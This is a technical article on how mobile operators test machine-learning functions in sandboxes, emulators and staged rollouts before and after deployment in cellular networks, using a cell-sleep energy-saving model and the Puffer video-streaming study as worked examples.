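# Sandbox testing before deployment and runtime protection for machine-learning inference functions in cellular networks

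## Where machine-learning models act in a cellular network

Cellular network operators use machine-learning models to predict how busy each cell will be, to steer traffic between cells, and to choose which cells can sleep when few phones need them. If a model makes a mistake on the live network, people in the affected cells may get slow connections or none. Operators have two kinds of safeguard against this. Sandbox testing means trying the model in an isolated environment, typically an emulated network, before it goes live. Runtime protection limits harm once the model is live by monitoring its performance, checking its actions before they reach the network, and falling back to an earlier model or to control without machine learning.

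Both safeguards apply to ML inference functions, which are network or management functions that use a trained model to produce predictions or decisions. The term comes from 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes the 4G and 5G specifications. Its main specification for managing these functions is TS 28.105, published by ETSI, the European standards institute, as *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025). The damage a function can do depends a good deal on where it sits in the network, how fast it acts and whether its output passes through anything else before reaching a base station.

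### The parts of the network

The radio access network, or RAN, consists of the base stations and the radio links to phones. A base station serves one or more cells, each covering an area, and hands a phone over to another cell when the phone moves or the cell fills up. The RAN connects to the core network, which authenticates subscribers, sets up their sessions and carries their data to the internet or to other phones. A separate management system configures the equipment in both networks and collects alarms and measurements from it. 3GPP has put inference functions in the RAN, the core network and the management system.

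3GPP's overall description of the 5G radio access network (RAN), *38.300 v19.3.0*, lists energy saving, load balancing and mobility optimisation among the uses of machine learning. Load balancing moves phones from full cells to emptier ones. Mobility optimisation concerns handover decisions, such as when to move a phone and to which cell. Models are useful for these functions mainly because they can predict. Load changes quickly, and according to a 3GPP working draft, decisions based on current or past load can bounce phones back and forth between cells or overload the cell that receives them. Inference for these RAN functions runs in the base station, while training can run there or in the management system.

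The core has the network data analytics function (NWDAF). 3GPP gave it its own specification, TS 23.288, in Release 16 of the 5G standards, according to *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025). Release 17 split the function into one part that trains models and another that runs them and offers the analytics to other functions, according to Lin. The management system's counterpart is management data analytics (MDA). Operators can run virtual networks, called network slices, for particular customers or services on shared equipment. In one example from 3GPP's *7 Use cases and requirements for MDA capabilities and services*, MDA uses data on where a slice's users are and how they move to work out which groups of cells should cover them, with as few cells as possible.

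The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that specifies open interfaces for the RAN, adds another place where models can run. Its architecture divides the base station into a central unit, a distributed unit and a radio unit, and connects them to two outside controllers called RAN intelligent controllers (RICs). The near-real-time RIC hosts applications called xApps. The non-real-time RIC belongs to the management side and hosts applications called rApps. An xApp or rApp need not contain a trained model, but any that does is an inference function.

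The near-real-time RIC reaches the base station over an interface named E2. The training firm 5GWorldPro (2026) breaks the exchange into four steps:

1. The xApp subscribes to reports from the base station.
2. The base station sends them, periodically or when some event occurs. They contain key performance measurements (KPMs), such as a cell's load or throughput.
3. The xApp works out a control action from the data.
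4. The xApp sends a control message back over E2, and the base station changes its parameters.

rApps work at one remove. CCI's *O-RAN Non-RT RIC*, part of a research testbed's documentation, describes how the slower controller sends policies for single phones or groups of phones to the faster one and receives basic feedback on them.

### How fast each control loop runs

*Understanding O-RAN* (2022) gives a time scale of 10 milliseconds to 1 second for the near-real-time RIC and more than 1 second for the non-real-time RIC. The scheduler in the base station's distributed unit sits below both and allots radio resources to phones. It has to finish within 10 milliseconds, according to *An Overview of O-RAN Architecture*, a page by the equipment vendor Parallel Wireless. The three control loops run in parallel and may interact.

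| Control loop | Where it runs | Time scale | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Distributed unit of the base station | Under 10 ms | Allotting radio resources to phones |
| xApp | Near-real-time RIC | 10 ms to 1 s | Steering traffic between cells |
| rApp | Non-real-time RIC | More than 1 s | Choosing cells to switch off |

These times also limit how long safeguards can take. Nobody can review an xApp's commands individually at ten or more per second, so any check on them has to be automatic and fit inside the loop along with the model's own computation. An rApp that plans which cells will sleep that night leaves time for a slower check, perhaps even for an engineer to review the plan.

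### Advice and action

Some inference functions, such as the NWDAF and MDA, only produce analytics, and a consumer decides what to do with them. "Consumer" is 3GPP's term for the network function, management function or operator staff that receives the output. According to ETSI, a consumer might do nothing because it lacks confidence in the output, because the action could conflict with another one, or because the output calls for no action.

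Other functions act on their own output. *TP to 37.817 on AI/ML based network energy saving* (2022), a working draft by the equipment maker ZTE for a 3GPP study, describes how a base station would do this. The base station runs the model on its own data, data from neighbouring stations and signal measurements from phones, then carries out the energy-saving action the model outputs. It receives feedback about the effects afterwards. An xApp that sends control messages over E2 also acts on its own output.

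TS 28.105 makes a related distinction in how a function reports what its models can do. For a model that makes decisions, the report lists the objects it controls, the parameters it sets on them and the network metrics it is meant to improve. For a model that only analyses, the report lists the objects and characteristics it analyses, but no parameters.

In practice, whether a model's output is advice or a control command depends on what uses it as much as on the model. A load forecast is advice if an engineer reads it, but it is in effect a control command if a script uses it to move phones out of any cell with a predicted load above 80 percent, even though the model and its accuracy have not changed. An operator deciding how much protection a function needs would therefore have to trace its output to whatever finally changes a setting.

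### A model that puts cells to sleep

Energy saving is one example of what these models can affect. Operators often build cells in layers, with a coverage cell serving a wide area and booster cells inside that area adding capacity for busy hours. At night, a booster may use power to serve a few phones that the coverage cell could serve just as well.

Clause *6.2 Solutions for energy saving* of 3GPP's energy-efficiency specification describes how to put a booster cell to sleep. In the centralised version, the management system collects load measurements from the booster and from the cells that could take over, decides that the booster should sleep, and changes its configuration. The booster can first hand its phones over to its neighbours. It then powers down and notifies the management system. To decide when to wake it, the management system monitors the neighbours' load, since a sleeping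 cell has no traffic to measure. In the distributed version, the operator sets load thresholds and permitted hours, and the base station decides by itself. O-RAN developers usually write this function as an rApp, which has to notify the traffic-steering xApp of which cell is about to sleep.

Putting a cell to sleep does not require machine learning, since a fixed rule can do it whenever the load falls below a threshold. ZTE objects that a good threshold is hard to choose and that current load does not indicate what the load will be in the next hour. A model can predict the load instead. In its simplest form, it takes the cell's load, the time of day and the neighbours' load, and outputs an instruction to put the cell to sleep or keep it awake. ZTE's longer list of inputs includes predicted movements of phones, their signal measurements, and the energy efficiency and energy state of neighbouring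 stations. Its outputs include the cells that should take over the traffic. For forecasting, an open-source project of the O-RAN Software Community (O-RAN SC) uses both conventional methods, such as random forests, and recurrent neural networks.

Putting cells to sleep lowers the electricity bill. An industry estimate in ONF's *SMaRT 5G White Paper* (2023) puts sleep time at about 1.1 billion cell-hours a year, 14 percent of all cell-hours in the network it considers. At 200 watts per power amplifier and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that saves about $22 million a year, or roughly $25 for each cell in the network. The savings are calculated from assumed averages, not measured. At the 30 cents per kilowatt-hour that ONF gives for some European countries, they would triple.

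If a model underestimates demand and switches a cell off, the cells still on have to carry more traffic than they have room for. ZTE warns that a wrong switch-off may seriously degrade the network's performance. It may also fail to save energy, because neighbouring base stations may use more extra power than the switched-off cell saves. If the remaining cells do not fully cover the sleeping cell's area, part of that area loses signal, so a draft discussed at 3GPP allows a booster cell to be switched off only if the overlap is adequate. A phone in a coverage hole with no other network in reach cannot make any calls, including emergency calls.

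Wrongly putting a cell to sleep can do far more harm than wrongly keeping it awake. Keeping a cell awake for an hour when it could have slept wastes 0.2 kilowatt-hours on ONF's figures, or two cents of electricity. The harm from putting a cell to sleep for an hour when someone needs it could range from almost none to a death.

The energy-saving function is usually judged by 3GPP's target for it, energy efficiency, which is the volume of data carried divided by the energy consumed, in bits per joule. This measure can improve even when a sleeping cell leaves a coverage hole. If the network carries 1 percent less data because of the hole but uses 5 percent less energy, efficiency rises by about 4 percent. The neighbouring cells' load, which is the signal for waking the cell, would not reveal the hole either, because phones without coverage add no load to any cell.

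### From training to live use

TS 28.105 sets out a lifecycle for models like this one. With validation counted separately, it has six steps:

1. **Training** runs recorded data through the model and adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. It produces a trained model.
2. **Validation** runs the model on data set aside from the same data set. It produces a second performance score to compare with the score on the training data.
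3. **Testing** uses data that played no part in training or validation. It produces a test report.
4. **Emulation** runs the model in an environment that imitates its expected operating conditions. It produces a report on how the model performed there.
5. **Loading** makes the model available to the inference function. It produces a function that is ready for the operator to activate.
6. **Inference** runs live data through the model. It produces the predictions or decisions that the network uses.

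A model that performs poorly in validation, testing or emulation is retrained, and one that performs poorly in live use can be retrained too. 3GPP formally treats validation as part of training, and the order of the steps can vary with the technique. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model learns by trial and error from its own actions, so training and acting are hard to separate.

3GPP standardises how the model is managed and leaves the algorithm inside it to the vendor. An operator may therefore have little more to go on than the model's inputs, its outputs and the reports from each step. Those reports can hide how serious an error is. One of the standard indicators for testing is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between prediction and truth, which treats an overestimate of load the same as an underestimate of equal size. For the cell-sleep model, an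 overestimate wastes two cents' worth of electricity, while an underestimate may overload neighbouring cells.

Testing has a further limit because test data are recorded. If the booster was awake throughout the recording, the data include its load and its neighbours' load in that state, but no direct evidence of what the neighbours would have carried with the booster asleep. A model could forecast every hour in the test set correctly and still cause harm through the action based on its forecast.

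Emulation is the first step at which someone can observe the effects of a model's actions, and it is optional. Al-Kanani and Yao (2025), in *AI/ML Management*, a presentation by two delegates to the 3GPP group responsible for TS 28.105, describe it as a way to reduce risk before deployment. 3GPP's radio specification, *38.300 v19.3.0*, requires a model to be trained, validated and tested before deployment, but does not require emulation. Yet TS 28.105 warns that a model's performance in the production network is hard to predict, because the training environment is not identical to that network, and that applying a model directly may harm the network. A cell-sleep model can therefore meet all these requirements without having switched off any cell, even an emulated one, before it runs on the live network.

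## Emulating an inference function before deployment

Emulation normally comes between testing and loading in the 3GPP lifecycle. In TS 28.105, ETSI defines inference emulation as running the inference process in an emulation environment to evaluate a model's performance before deploying it.

### How emulation differs from testing

Testing and emulation both begin when a consumer, usually the operator, sends a request to a part of the management system that 3GPP calls the producer. After a test, the producer reports the model's output for each test example and its score on indicators such as accuracy or mean squared error.

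For emulation, the consumer also chooses and configures an environment, for instance by setting the scope of the run. The producer runs inference there and reports the results, which should indicate whether the model works correctly in a particular runtime context, meaning the conditions the operator intends to use it in. An operator with one model for weekdays and another for weekends would need a separate run for each model. The report can also cover the whole inference function, so it may reveal faults in the software around the model.

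Clause 6.3 of TS 28.105, which covers emulation, does not specify which measurements the report must include. ETSI lists seven performance indicators for testing but none in this clause, so the operator and the vendor have to agree on what counts as a good result.

Emulation differs from evaluation on a test set mainly in that the model's output can affect its later inputs. The examples in a test set are fixed in advance, but in an emulated network the output can take effect, and the model then receives measurements from the changed network.

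Suppose the cell-sleep model predicts that a booster's phones will need 20 percent of the coverage cell's capacity over the next hour, but they need 30 percent. A test that only compares predictions with actual demand records an error of 10 percentage points, however busy the coverage cell is. In an emulated network, the booster goes to sleep and its phones move to the coverage cell. If that cell was 40 percent full, its load rises to 70 percent and users notice no change. If it was 75 percent full, demand reaches 105 percent of its capacity, and some phones slow down or lose their connections.

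3GPP does not require an emulation environment to let the model's actions affect its later inputs. Clause 6.3 allows environments to imitate live conditions "to different extents". An environment that only replays old measurements and logs the model's outputs would seem to qualify, but it would add little to an ordinary test. Before relying on an emulation report, an operator would want to know whether the environment included this feedback.

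The operator would also have to make sure that the emulation results affect whether a model is loaded. TS 28.105 allows the management system to load new models without a request each time, under a policy that the operator sets. ETSI's examples of what the policy could contain are a threshold for test performance, a threshold for the performance of the model already in use, and a schedule of permitted times. An operator that wants models to pass emulation before they are loaded would have to add that condition.

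### The ITU-T sandbox

Clause 6.3 covers how to request an emulation, but not how to build the environment for it. ITU-T, the standards arm of the United Nations' telecommunications agency, has designed such an environment, called the machine-learning sandbox, for training and testing models and evaluating their effects on the network.

The first design appeared in ITU-T's *Machine learning sandbox for future networks including IMT-2020* (2020), a non-binding informative document. IMT-2020 is the agency's name for 5G. The formal standard, Recommendation Y.3181, developed from this document. The draft submitted for approval, ITU-T's *Architectural framework for Machine Learning Sandbox in future networks including IMT-2020* (2022), keeps most of the first design's parts but groups them differently.

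ITU-T wants a sandbox partly because a model that improves a network in the long run can temporarily make it worse. A model that learns by trial and error has to try some poor settings, and several such models sharing the same radio resources can compete and worsen each other's results. In a sandbox, neither problem affects subscribers.

The sandbox has four main parts:

- The simulated underlay network stands in for the real network, which ITU-T calls the underlay. It contains simulated network functions that act as sources of data for the model and others that act as sinks, which receive the model's output. Evaluation plug-ins attached to these functions score the model.
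- The simulation manager sets up and runs the simulated network. Its designer works out what the simulation needs, and its composer selects, installs and connects the tools. A monitoring agent tracks the run, and a post-processor converts raw logs into a standard format.
- The evaluation pipeline is the chain of software from the data source through the model to the sink. It matches the pipeline on the live network, except that it connects to the simulated one.
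- Data handling stores the data and descriptions of their formats, and carries data between the simulated network and the pipeline.

A piece of management software outside the sandbox, the machine learning function orchestrator, sends requests to it and receives the reports.

Running the whole pipeline can reveal faults that lie outside the model. If the pipeline passes on a cell's load as a fraction when the model expects a percentage, even a sound model will process a fully loaded cell as 1% loaded. Testing the model alone on a correctly prepared data set would miss this error.

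The evaluation plug-ins can measure the model's accuracy, computation time and memory use. Computation time is easy to overlook because a simulator can stop its clock while the model computes. An xApp that takes three seconds to reach a decision could therefore do well in simulation, even though its control loop on the live network allows at most one second.

ITU-T also requires the sandbox to run several pipelines at once and evaluate their combined effect on the network. An operator could then test the cell-sleep model together with the traffic-steering model that moves the displaced phones to cells with room for them. Even if each model works well alone, traffic steering might move phones onto a booster just as the cell-sleep model is about to switch it off.

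The draft contains 26 requirements, 20 of them mandatory. One mandatory requirement is a sanity check that the simulated network operates correctly. Similarity to the live network is covered under data quality, which is only a recommendation. A sandbox could therefore meet every mandatory requirement and work as designed, yet still imitate the operator's network poorly.

### The cell-sleep model in the sandbox

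ITU-T set out in 2020 how a model goes through the sandbox, from the first request to the final report. Applied to the cell-sleep model, and using the division of work from 2022, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The orchestrator queries the sandbox for suitable simulators. It receives a list of candidates with details such as running time and accuracy, and the operator chooses a configuration.
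2. The simulation designer works out what to simulate. The cell-sleep model needs at least a coverage cell, some boosters, phones that move around and use data, and figures for the power each cell draws when awake and asleep. The composer then installs the simulator, which might be ns-3, a widely used network simulator.
3. The sandbox runs sanity tests. One test might switch off a booster without involving the model, to check that its phones move to the coverage cell. The orchestrator decides whether the results are acceptable.
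4. The simulation starts. The simulated cells send their load to the model, which outputs an instruction to sleep or stay awake for each booster. The simulated network carries out the instructions, moves the phones and calculates the new load, which becomes the model's next input.
5. The post-processor extracts results from the logs, such as the energy saved, the load on each cell and the number of phones that lost their connections.
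6. The orchestrator receives the report, which can be a simple "OK" or "not OK", a percentage of reliability, or a set of performance figures.

A report that gives only an overall percentage can hide a serious failure. A model that handles 364 of 365 simulated nights well is 99.7 percent reliable, but the night it fails might be New Year's Eve, when the city centre is full of people and half the boosters are in sleep mode. ITU-T requires the sandbox to allow evaluation of individual test cases, so that an operator can find the one that failed.

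For this model, a simulator has an advantage over the live network because it can reveal coverage holes that load measurements miss. It tracks every simulated phone, including those without a signal, so it can count how many the model has cut off. This count is only as accurate as the simulated radio signals. If the simulated coverage cell reaches a basement that the real one cannot, the hole will not appear in the simulation.

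Operators can also train models in the sandbox, which helps when live data are scarce or private. But if an operator trains and evaluates a model in the same simulator, the model may learn patterns that exist only in that simulator. For example, simulated crowds might always leave a stadium over exactly half an hour, and the model might learn to put the boosters to sleep as soon as that half hour is up. It would score well in the sandbox but perform badly when a real match went to extra time. Operators would be more likely to notice this problem if they evaluated the model in a second simulator, built by different people.

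### Choosing an environment

ITU-T's sandbox can be software or a managed test network, but it is always isolated. Nokia's *Input to DraftCR TS28.105 update ML inference emulation* (2025), a draft change to clause 6.3 for a 3GPP meeting in August 2025, includes the real network under constraints among its four examples of environments. The other three are a simulation, a digital twin of the network, and a test network.

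A simulator calculates how a network would behave. It can represent a real or made-up town, and an operator can simulate a year of nights without waiting a year. It can also produce situations that have never occurred on the operator's network, such as three neighbouring sites losing power together. Its results depend on its developers' assumptions about radio signals, equipment and people.

A network digital twin is a virtual copy of a particular network, kept up to date with measurements. ITU-T gives an example without using the term, in which the orchestrator tracks changes in path loss, the weakening of a signal between antenna and phone, and has the simulation designer update the sandbox. For the cell-sleep model, path loss determines whether the coverage cell can reach the phones that a booster served before going to sleep. But a twin still has to calculate the effects of actions that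 have never been taken on the real network, such as putting a booster to sleep on a Friday evening, because there are no measurements of them.

A test network uses real base stations and often real phones, so it can reveal problems that a simulator's developers did not think of, such as a base station that takes several minutes to wake up. However, its traffic is artificial, and it is usually small, so a laboratory network with two cells, for example, cannot show how switching off a booster affects a whole district.

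A trial on the live network involves real equipment, people and traffic, but the constraints that make it safer also make it less realistic. For instance, a trial restricted to quiet hours provides no evidence about how the function performs during busy ones.

| Environment | What is real | What is imitated or missing | Risk to subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Possibly some of the input data | Equipment, radio signals, phones and people | None |
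| Network digital twin | Layout and recent measurements of one network | The network's response to new actions | None |
| Test network | Equipment and often phones | Ordinary traffic and the scale of a live network | None if isolated |
| Live network under constraints | Equipment, people and traffic | Whatever the constraints exclude | Depends on the constraints |

These environments cannot be ranked simply by realism, because a test network has more realistic equipment than a digital twin but less realistic traffic. The best choice depends on what the operator is most unsure about. For the cell-sleep model, that is probably whether the neighbouring cells can carry the extra load, which a good twin could estimate better than a small laboratory. The laboratory is better for checking whether a base station carries out the sleep command properly. An operator could also use several environments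 in turn, starting with those that cannot harm anyone.

Nokia also proposed that the emulation report should identify the environment. This seems worthwhile because an "OK" from a generic simulator is much weaker evidence than one from a detailed twin of the network in question. The requirements in clause 6.3 do not include this proposal.

3GPP had not adopted Nokia's wording in clause 6.3 by October 2025, when ETSI published version 19.3.0 of TS 28.105. That version omits both the list of environments and Nokia's proposed sentence that a function configured for emulation takes no traffic. It mentions only that environments differ in scope, performance and other factors. The clause may have changed since, because the specification had reached version 19.4.0 by February 2026, according to Nokia's *Use case ambiguities and descriptions* (2026). *Replace TS28105_AiMlNrm.yaml with the latest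 version in R19* (ruiyue, 2026) updated the specification's machine-readable interface file to version 19.5.0, but the changes concern training.

Elsewhere, version 19.3.0 does allow models to be trained by reinforcement learning in the live network. The consumer can state a preference for a simulated environment or the live network. If it prefers the live network, it can set a minimum level of performance or a maximum rate of deterioration. 3GPP has therefore already accepted constrained use of the live network for training, though not in its clause on emulation.

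### Where emulation ends and deployment begins

If emulation can take place on the live network, operators need a way to tell it apart from deployment. Nokia writes that a function under emulation is not in normal operation, which it equates with taking traffic, so operators could check whether the function takes traffic. This test works for a base station but not for many inference functions. A cell-sleep rApp never takes traffic, because it runs in the management system and changes the settings of the cells that do. Under a literal reading of Nokia's condition, the rApp could switch off cells across a whole city and still count as under emulation.

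It is better to call a run emulation only if the model's output cannot change the service that a real subscriber receives. Otherwise, the operator has deployed the model, even if only briefly or in a small area, and needs runtime protection. This test is stricter than Nokia's, which would count some runs on the live network as emulation even though Nokia notes that they can affect users, unlike runs in a digital twin.

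In shadow mode, the model receives live data, but the operator records its outputs without acting on them, and the existing system stays in control. The model's decisions cannot affect subscribers, so shadow mode counts as emulation even though the model may run on the operator's live computers.

Shadow mode avoids the problem of unrealistic input data, but like a recorded test set, it can't show the results of decisions that weren't carried out. Suppose the model would put a booster to sleep at 11 p.m. and the existing rule keeps it awake until 1 a.m. The log records how much traffic the booster carried in those two hours, but not how well the neighbouring cells would have handled that traffic without it. The operator therefore sees the result of the model's decision only when the model and the rule agree, and has to estimate it in the cases where they disagree, which are the reason for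 having a new model. The model's inputs at midnight also come from a network in which the booster is still awake, so shadow mode doesn't test the model in the situations its own decisions would create.

Operators set aside maintenance windows, usually at night, for upgrades and repairs. Nokia gives the maintenance window as an example of when the live network could serve as an emulation environment. Under the subscriber test, a trial in that window is emulation on real equipment if the operator has first moved all phones to other cells and made sure that the area keeps its coverage. If phones are still connected, or someone could walk into the area and need a signal, the trial is a short deployment, because putting a cell to sleep could still stop someone from calling an ambulance.

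Emptying the cells also prevents the operator from learning most of what it needs to know about this model. The trial is useful for checking that the boosters go to sleep and wake up on command, but with no phones to move, it cannot test whether the coverage cell has room for the boosters' phones.

A staged rollout starts with a small share of the network, such as 1 percent of cells, and expands if the results are good. This is deployment, because the model's decisions affect everyone in the chosen cells. In TS 28.105, it fits naturally into activation, the step that switches on a function's inference capability. ETSI wants the operator to be able to activate and deactivate each loaded copy of a model individually. A staged rollout limits how many people the model can harm, and it provides evidence that no sandbox can, because real neighbouring cells have to carry real traffic.

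How the operator chooses the cells affects what it can learn from the trial. If it picks 1 percent at random, and each cell has six neighbours, about 94 percent (0.99⁶) of the chosen cells will have no neighbour in the trial. When the model puts one of these cells to sleep, all its neighbours still follow the old rule and are probably awake. In a full rollout, the model may put several neighbours to sleep on the same night, and the cells still awake have to take the load from all of them. A trial in one connected district would be more likely to reveal this, but it would also concentrate any harm there.

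In online reinforcement learning, a model trains on the live network while controlling it. ETSI notes that testing and emulation may not happen as separate steps in this case, and version 19.3.0 does not support this mode. Under the subscriber test, such a model counts as deployed from its first action. A model that learns offline, from data collected in advance, can go through testing and emulation like any other.

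### From a passed test to a decision to deploy

An operator that deploys a model because it did well in a sandbox is making an inference from the sandbox to the live network. That inference is justified if four premises hold:

1. The sandbox represents the live network well enough for the decisions that the model makes.
2. The test runs cover enough of the situations that the model will meet.
3. The network and the model stay as they were during the test.
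4. Nobody shapes the model's inputs to mislead it.

The sandbox does not have to match the live network in every respect. For the cell-sleep model, it must accurately simulate where the coverage cell's signal reaches and how much traffic will move when a booster goes to sleep. An error of a few decibels in the simulated signal inside buildings might cut users off, while an error in the simulated price of electricity would only distort the estimated savings.

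The number of test runs needed depends on the size of the network and the harm a mistake can do. Suppose the model controls one booster for 1,000 simulated nights without a harmful mistake. If the nights are independent and representative of real ones, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the rate of such mistakes is below about 0.3 percent a night. That rate would still allow about one mistake a year for a single booster, or 150 a night for an operator with 50,000 boosters. The calculation also assumes that the sandbox is realistic, since running more nights does not correct for a simulator with the wrong radio coverage.

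Conditions can change after the sandbox test even if nobody makes a mistake. A new housing estate or a popular new video app can alter traffic within months, and a software update can change how quickly a base station wakes up. The operator may also retrain the model, in which case the sandbox result applies to the earlier version.

The premise about inputs concerns deliberate interference. The cell-sleep model relies on load reports from many cells. An attacker who falsifies these reports could make a busy booster look idle, and the model might switch the booster off even though the model responded correctly to every genuine report in the sandbox. An operator can include some false reports in the test runs, but an attacker could use others that the tests didn't cover.

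An operator can improve its sandbox and run more tests before deployment, but the network may still change, or someone may tamper with the reports, after the model has started making decisions that affect subscribers.

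## How far a sandbox result holds for the live network

An operator can rely on a sandbox result only if the sandbox behaves enough like the live network and the tests cover enough of what happens there. Engineers call the difference between a model's performance in a simulated or emulated network and its performance in the real one the sim-to-real gap. Nobody can measure this gap before deployment, so the operator has to estimate it from what it knows about the simulator and from how other models performed after deployment.

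### Where the gap comes from

Radio propagation is hard to copy. Many digital twins use ray tracing, in which software follows radio waves through a three-dimensional model of an area and adds up the paths that reach each phone. Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks* that the model may omit or misplace objects, and that its developers may not know how strongly each surface reflects. Small errors can matter because waves arriving by different paths interfere with each other. A 5G signal at 3.5 gigahertz has a wavelength of about 8.6 centimetres. Misplacing a wall in the model by 2 centimetres can change the length of a reflected path by almost half a wavelength, enough to make two waves cancel when they should reinforce each other.

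The cell-sleep model depends less on this fine pattern than on whether the coverage cell reaches a street at all, so a missing building would distort its test more than a slightly misplaced wall would.

Simulated traffic tends to be smoother than real traffic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a digital twin may match average traffic but fail on rare bursts. Bursts are the main risk for a cell-sleep model because they can overload the coverage cell that takes on a sleeping cell's traffic. A coverage cell with a steady load of 50 percent can always take on another 30 percent, but one with the same average load that swings between 10 and 90 percent will sometimes overload.

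Simulators also lack the details of vendors' equipment. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of controllers that learn by trial and error, simulators cannot fully reproduce details such as protocol implementations, scheduling behaviour, hardware imperfections and processing delays. Some of these details are bugs. In one open-source 5G system, according to *OpenTwin* (2026), the software that handles E2 commands can report success even though the scheduler has not changed. This failure would not appear in a simulator that carries out every command.

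Developers could correct many of these errors if they had enough measurements from the live network, but they rarely have them. Ruah and colleagues note that real data are expensive to collect and that existing data sets often miss local conditions. Buildings, cell layouts and traffic differ so much between sites that data from one city may be of little use in another.

Simulating less of the network can narrow the gap between sandbox and live results. *EdgeRIC* (2023) describes a twin that runs the real base station and controller code and replaces only the radios with virtual ones. Ordinary internet applications can run on it end to end. The paper concludes that the twin has very little sim-to-real gap, which seems right for software faults. But the radio channel is still simulated or generated from a trace, so the twin could badly mispredict which phones a cell can reach. The twin also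 uses an open-source base station, so an operator would need to substitute its own vendors' code.

*AtlasRAN* (2026) sorts open-source 5G test platforms by the claims their results can support. It cautions that data rates measured through software radios do not establish a network's capacity over the air, and that seeing a control loop stabilize in emulation does not establish how quickly it would respond once deployed.

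### The same controller in simulation and over the air

*Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) compares an xApp's behavior in simulation and on a hardware testbed. The xApp moves spare capacity from lightly loaded network slices into a shared pool and gives it to slices that need more. The simulation ran the xApp's real decision logic on synthetic load, and the later testbed runs used five off-the-shelf devices. In simulation, the load rose and fell smoothly past the xApp's thresholds of 50 and 100 percent, and each transfer of capacity was a clean step. On the testbed, the load jumped by tens of percentage points from one control cycle to the next, and the pool filled and emptied faster.

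The xApp still followed the same pattern of taking and giving back capacity, so the simulation was a fair test of its logic. The simulation predicted the numbers poorly, but the researchers had not expected its figures to match the real ones. They also smooth the load over three cycles, which would seem unnecessary from the simulation alone. Without such smoothing, a cell-sleep model might behave perfectly in a sandbox but switch a real booster cell off and on every few minutes.

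*X-RIC* (2026) took a controller that divides capacity among network slices, moved it from simulation to a testbed with an open-source base station and real 5G devices, and compared it there with alternatives, including a fixed, equal division. Such tests can show that a controller works over real radio links, but only at the small scale of a laboratory network.

### How many failures a clean test can hide

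Even a perfectly realistic sandbox can miss rare failures. The earlier bound of 0.3 percent for 1,000 clean nights comes from the rule of three, which puts the 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability at about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a failure. For example, a cell-sleep model might run for 3,000 cell-hours in an emulated network without a harmful failure. If it fails with probability *p* in each cell-hour, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent.

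A network of 10,000 cells runs for 240,000 cell-hours a day. At a failure rate of up to 0.1 percent per cell-hour, it could have up to 240 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 test hours without a failure are too few to show that.

The operator would need about 720,000 failure-free cell-hours to lower the bound to one failure a day. A simulator with 100 cells could produce them in 300 simulated days, which may be practical, but a laboratory with two real cells would need 41 years.

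The hours also have to be independent, and cell-hours often are not. An operator can collect 3,000 cell-hours by running one cell for 125 days or 125 cells for one day. If the model fails on public holidays, the one-day run covers at most one holiday, however many cells it includes.

The mix of hours can also differ between the sandbox and the live network. Suppose the model fails 30 percent of the time when a crowd suddenly arrives near a sleeping booster, and such crowds occur in 0.1 percent of sandbox hours but 2 percent of live hours.

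| | Sandbox | Live network |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hours with a sudden crowd | 0.1% | 2% |
| Failure rate during those hours | 30% | 30% |
| Failures from crowds, per cell-hour | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| Failures from crowds, per day in 10,000 cells | 72 | 1,440 |

The live failure rate from crowds is 20 times the sandbox's, although the sandbox simulates each crowd correctly. A 3,000-hour sandbox test would include about three crowds, and the model would have a 41 percent chance of handling them all without a failure. If it did, the operator would calculate an upper bound of 240 failures a day, although crowds alone would cause 1,440 a day on the live network. The bound is calculated correctly, but it applies only to a network with the sandbox's mix of hours.

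An operator that knows about sudden crowds can easily account for them. It can simulate 100 crowded hours, see about 30 failures, and multiply the failure rate by the share of live hours in which crowds occur. This doesn't work for conditions that nobody has thought of, so the operator depends on the sandbox to produce those in roughly the right proportion.

### Emulator-trained models on real viewers

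The largest test of these problems comes from video streaming rather than cellular network control. A streaming service cuts each video into chunks a few seconds long, stores each chunk in several sizes, and uses an algorithm to choose which size to send next. Chunks that are too large for the connection make the video stall, while chunks that are smaller than necessary reduce picture quality. Researchers had trained several of these algorithms in simulators and reported large gains.

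Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, tested video-streaming algorithms on the public. They built Puffer, a free website for live television, and randomly assigned each viewing session to an algorithm without telling the viewer which one. Their main experiment in 2019 covered 637,189 streams over about eight months.

| Algorithm | How it chooses chunks | Time stalled | Picture quality (higher is better) |
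|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Conventional planning, with a neural network trained on Puffer's own data to predict sending times | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| MPC-HM | Conventional planning, using an average of recent speeds | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| BBA | A simple rule based on how much video the viewer has in reserve | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | A neural network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
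| RobustMPC-HM | A more cautious version of MPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |

In its developers' tests, which included some on real networks, Pensieve beat BBA and both versions of MPC. On Puffer, its video stalled slightly less than BBA's but had a worse picture, so Pensieve was not clearly better than BBA, a much simpler rule. The comparison was a little unfair to Pensieve because it optimizes for a high data rate and did not receive the picture-quality scores that the other algorithms used.

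The result for Fugu is harder to dismiss. Yan and colleagues built an emulator much like the one that Pensieve's developers had used, with a fixed delay and connection speeds replayed from recordings by the US telecoms regulator. They trained a second Fugu in it and put both versions on the website. The emulator-trained version did far worse than every other algorithm, including the Fugu trained on Puffer's data. The relative performance of the other algorithms also differed between the emulator and real viewers. An operator that chooses among models by their sandbox scores could likewise pick one that does worse than the others on the live network.

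One explanation was that the recordings came from connections whose speeds differed markedly from those of Puffer's viewers. Yan and colleagues therefore retrained Pensieve on recordings from Puffer itself and ran another trial, with 244,028 streams. Pensieve improved but was still significantly worse than both BBA and Fugu, so more representative recordings did not close the gap, at least for this algorithm.

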